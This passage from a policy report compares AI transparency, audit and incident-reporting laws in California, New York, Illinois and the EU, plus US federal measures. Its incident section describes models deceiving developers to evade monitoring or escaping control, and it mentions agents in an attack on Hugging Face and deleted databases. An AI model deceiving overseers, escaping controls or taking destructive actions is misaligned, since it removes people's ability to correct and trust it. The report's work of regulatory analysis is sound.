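A large developer in California also has to comply with its own framework, and can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This could make evaluation and reporting methods indirectly enforceable. If a developer promised in its framework to include confidence intervals and the grader's error rates in every dangerous-capability report, leaving them out would break the law.

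The same rule gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible in their frameworks. A promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise of ten attempts per question. Stelling and colleagues found many vague phrases in companies' frameworks before SB 53 took effect. The penalty is also small. Even for the smallest company in the "large" category, it is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

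The three state laws also require frameworks to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". No such standard yet covers everything in the completed record earlier in this report. If one did, every large developer would have to explain publicly how it approaches that standard, even if the standard was voluntary.

### What New York and Illinois add

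New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of California's SB 53, but requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" in their frameworks. An unusually vague framework might therefore comply with SB 53 but violate the RAISE Act.

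The RAISE Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers. The office can make rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. This is probably the clearest route in American law to requiring developers to disclose their methods. For instance, the office could propose that each transparency report include the model settings and the scoring rule. Developers might object that the act lets the office consider such requirements but not impose them.

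The final version of the RAISE Act dropped a requirement for third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois then became the first state to require them. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one regulatory template.

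Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

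The audit report must state the auditor's methodology and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed. This is the only explicit requirement in the three state laws to publish a method, and it doesn't cover the developer's method. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act's section on frameworks and transparency reports. If the developer promised in its framework to keep the final test questions unseen until the last run, the auditor could look for evidence in the logs. Otherwise, the auditor could find the developer fully compliant without asking whether the questions were kept unseen.

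The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The state's emergency agency and attorney general are also entitled only to a redacted version. The act allows for the possibility that unredacted copies might reach them, because it exempts such copies from freedom-of-information requests. It would be simpler to give the state a clear right to the full report.

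Illinois also requires summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, so that others can verify claims about models more easily. This would help databases such as Evaluation Cards, but they would still get only the information that developers put in the summaries.

### Incident reports under the state laws

All three states use the same narrow definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers:

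- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, if this leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Most of the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 would probably not qualify. The wiki posts and the deleted databases injured nobody. The attack on Hugging Face would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls and had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could dispute whether they did.

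A report to the state must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, and a short description. In all three states, the reporting form must also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model. None of the laws requires the developer to report how it found the incident or how much of its activity it monitors, so the state couldn't use the number of reports to compare companies fairly.

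The reporting deadlines differ in length and in when they start. Suppose staff learn on 1 June that a model has probably caused a critical incident, but don't formally conclude this until 20 June. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief, so the report is due on 4 June. New York allows 72 hours from either those facts or a formal determination, which could mean 4 June or 23 June depending on how courts read "or". California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, which could mean 16 June or 5 July. Illinois's wording is the best for comparing companies, because a slow internal decision doesn't extend the deadline.

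### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must test these models using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. The technical documentation must describe their evaluation strategies in detail, including results and "evaluation criteria, metrics and the methodology on the identification of limitations".

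The documentation that EU law requires from AI developers goes well beyond a summary. The European Commission's AI Office can request it, and the Commission can evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough. The Commission's power to enforce these rules began in August 2026, and it can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The public has no general right to see the documents.

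The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show in another way that it complies with the act. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release the model. They publish a summary of the report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information.

The code's incident rules cover more than the American ones. They include serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would be more likely to qualify as an incident in Europe than in California.

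### Who must disclose what

| Law | What the developer or auditor must disclose | To whom | By when | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework, with reasons for material changes | Public website | In force since January 2026; changes within 30 days | Yes, with redactions |
| California SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments, results and outside evaluators' involvement | Public website | At or before release | Yes, with redactions |
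| California SB 53 | Summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority if there is imminent danger | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | No; anonymised totals go to the legislature and governor from 2027 |
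| New York RAISE Act | The same kinds of framework, release report and internal-use summary, with a detailed framework | Public website; state office for internal use | From January 2027, on similar schedules | Yes, except for internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | State office; another suitable authority if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | No; anonymised totals go to the governor and legislative leaders from 2028 |
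| Illinois SB 315 | Framework and machine-readable release summaries | Public website | Framework from January 2028; summaries at or before release | Yes, with redactions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audit report, including the audit's methodology | Public website, state agency and attorney general | Yearly audits from 2028; publication within 30 days of receipt | Yes, with redactions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | State agency and attorney general; another suitable authority if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | No; anonymised totals go to the legislature and governor from 2029 |
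| California SB 813 | Approved auditors' summaries of their standards and methodologies | Government Operations Agency and legislature | Yearly, starting at least 12 months after approval | The law doesn't require publication |
| EU AI Act | Detailed evaluation strategies and results | AI Office and national authorities | On request | No |
| EU code of practice | Report on each model | AI Office | By release | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |
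| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | No |

### Rules for auditors instead of tests

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two more bills. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 deals with "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as having expertise in assessing AI risks.

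An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a public commission to publish common standards for how auditors assess AI systems, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. One set would have covered minimum legal compliance, and a more demanding set emerging best practice. Legislators later removed the commission, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

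The final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for recognising auditors. Applicants must explain which benchmarks, metrics and methodologies they propose to use. The state can therefore reject an auditor whose methods look weak, but two recognised auditors could still use different methods and reach different conclusions about the same model. The law doesn't require any developer to hire a recognised auditor.

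SB 813 keeps one useful part of the earlier plan, a requirement that the agency convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature. These groups could agree on definitions or a test record more publicly than a private industry agreement would allow. The agency must also review its criteria regularly and, where practicable, align them with existing audit standards.

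### Putting SB 53 into practice

On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues of how California should implement SB 53. *Trust but Verify* describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims.

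The study identifies early choices that could shape the system for years, including which companies to cover, how much detail to require in frameworks and how officials should sort incident information. Singer and colleagues think California needs to build on SB 53 by strengthening its evaluation ecosystem and making sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The text of SB 53 seems to provide only weak means of verifying what developers say. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives summaries of internal risks, but the law doesn't let it inspect tests or demand logs. The attorney general can sue, and could probably obtain records during a lawsuit, but usually needs some reason to suspect a violation first. Whistleblowers may provide that reason, since SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical risks when they report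 serious dangers or violations. More detailed frameworks would also help by giving outsiders specific promises to check.

Several people who worked on the study have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law. One writer is now at the Office of Emergency Services, another is at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. According to the study's disclosure of these moves, they had finished their work on it beforehand.

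### The secret federal framework

The federal government has chosen much less disclosure. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework for testing models before release (Executive Order 14409). Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), an opinion piece by an AI policy consultant, the White House has said it will keep the framework secret.

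Participation is formally voluntary, but Michelle De Mooy argues that companies probably comply because resisting would be worse for them. She points to a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's leading models that summer under an export-control order, and to a two-week restricted release of GPT-5.6.

There are good reasons to keep some of this testing secret, but De Mooy notes that export-control rules have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, with classified assessment methods. She proposes that the government publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, along with yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

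Without that information, a developer could announce that its model had completed the government's review, and customers would not know whether the model had passed a demanding test or just waited 30 days. De Mooy also writes that the administration reportedly told CAISI, the federal centre that drafts evaluation guidance, to stop publishing its assessments of models. That would make it harder to compare CAISI's published guidance with its practice.

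Two federal bills were still proposals when De Mooy wrote in August. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require transparency, independent audits and security testing, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. A federal law could override the state laws, and SB 53 explicitly states that it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

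### What the White House accord adds

OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord mainly changes the timing, because the companies could hire auditors more than a year before Illinois requires it. A board committee might also give the auditor someone to report to outside the teams that build and sell the models. But the pledge is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", so a company could keep it by letting an evaluator run a few tests, without showing anyone its logs or incident files. The accord also doesn't set a common method, so six companies could each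 honour it with a different kind of review, and nobody could compare them.

### Who could maintain a common method?

The four main candidates to maintain a common method differ in who pays, who can compel disclosure, who decides on changes and who can refuse to comply.

| Candidate | Who pays | Who can compel disclosure | Who decides on changes | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | Member companies | Nobody by law; the body can set conditions of membership | Members, unless they appoint an independent board | Non-members, and members willing to leave |
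| Government standards agency | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The agency or a regulator, if a law allows it | Officials, usually after public comment | Any developer, while the standard is voluntary |
| International network of institutes | Member governments | Nobody directly; each government depends on its own laws | Member institutes | Developers and member governments |
| Auditors' association | Auditors, and indirectly their donors or clients | Nobody by law; auditors can decline work that doesn't meet their conditions | Member auditors | Developers that can find a less demanding auditor |

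Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body in July 2026. The closest existing example is the Frontier Model Forum. Its members know their own testing systems better than any outsider, and such a body could probably update a method within weeks.

The members of an industry body would also be deciding how to measure themselves. Suppose six companies vote on a change, and each has an independent 20% chance of opposing it because the change would make its own models look worse. The change would pass only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶) if the vote had to be unanimous, and about 90% of the time if four votes were enough. Even under majority rule, members could keep a weak method whenever it suited most of them, so the body would need an independent board with the final say on changes.

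A standards agency such as NIST is more independent of the companies. It publishes drafts and invites comments, so outsiders can see how a method develops. But NIST's evaluation guidance is voluntary, and a change of administration can quickly alter an agency's priorities. CAISI, for example, was reportedly told to stop publishing. Europe's AI Act gives standards more force, because a developer that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers.

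The international network has the most relevant experience, because its members have already run joint tests. It also depends less on any one government, although it built its 2026 guide on an American draft. Its weakness is that it can recommend a record format but can't require OpenAI or Google to fill it in.

Auditors would probably be the first to notice a gap in the method, because they would be unable to verify a claim. The AI Evaluator Forum already has its AEF-1 standard for independence and access. Illinois requires its audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which gives auditors an opening to do more. Auditing has general standards, but as Cotra points out, there are no settled methods for measuring whether a company might lose control of its AI. Whoever writes the first widely used methods could shape every compulsory audit from 2028. A group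 of auditors might be tempted to write rules that create more work for auditors, or easy rules that attract clients.

No candidate has both the technical experience and the legal power, so it makes sense to divide the job. The international network could maintain the test record and the incident definitions, with a dated log of changes. NIST could adapt them for American use, and New York's office, which is funded by the developers it regulates, could propose making the basic fields compulsory. National statistics offices already work in a similar way, applying definitions from international manuals under the authority of national laws.

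The state laws also allow for a common incident standard. All three let developers satisfy some or all of their duties by following a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document. California and New York require that document to have incident-reporting rules at least roughly as strict as their own, and New York also requires copies of the reports. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required independent audits. A single federal document could therefore replace three reporting systems, but the secret framework under Executive Order 14409 is a poor candidate because the public couldn't check whether it was equivalent.

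Developers could adopt the test record now by writing it into their own frameworks. They would then be legally bound to follow it, immediately in California and from January 2027 in New York. In Illinois, an independent auditor would check every year from 2028 whether they had followed it.
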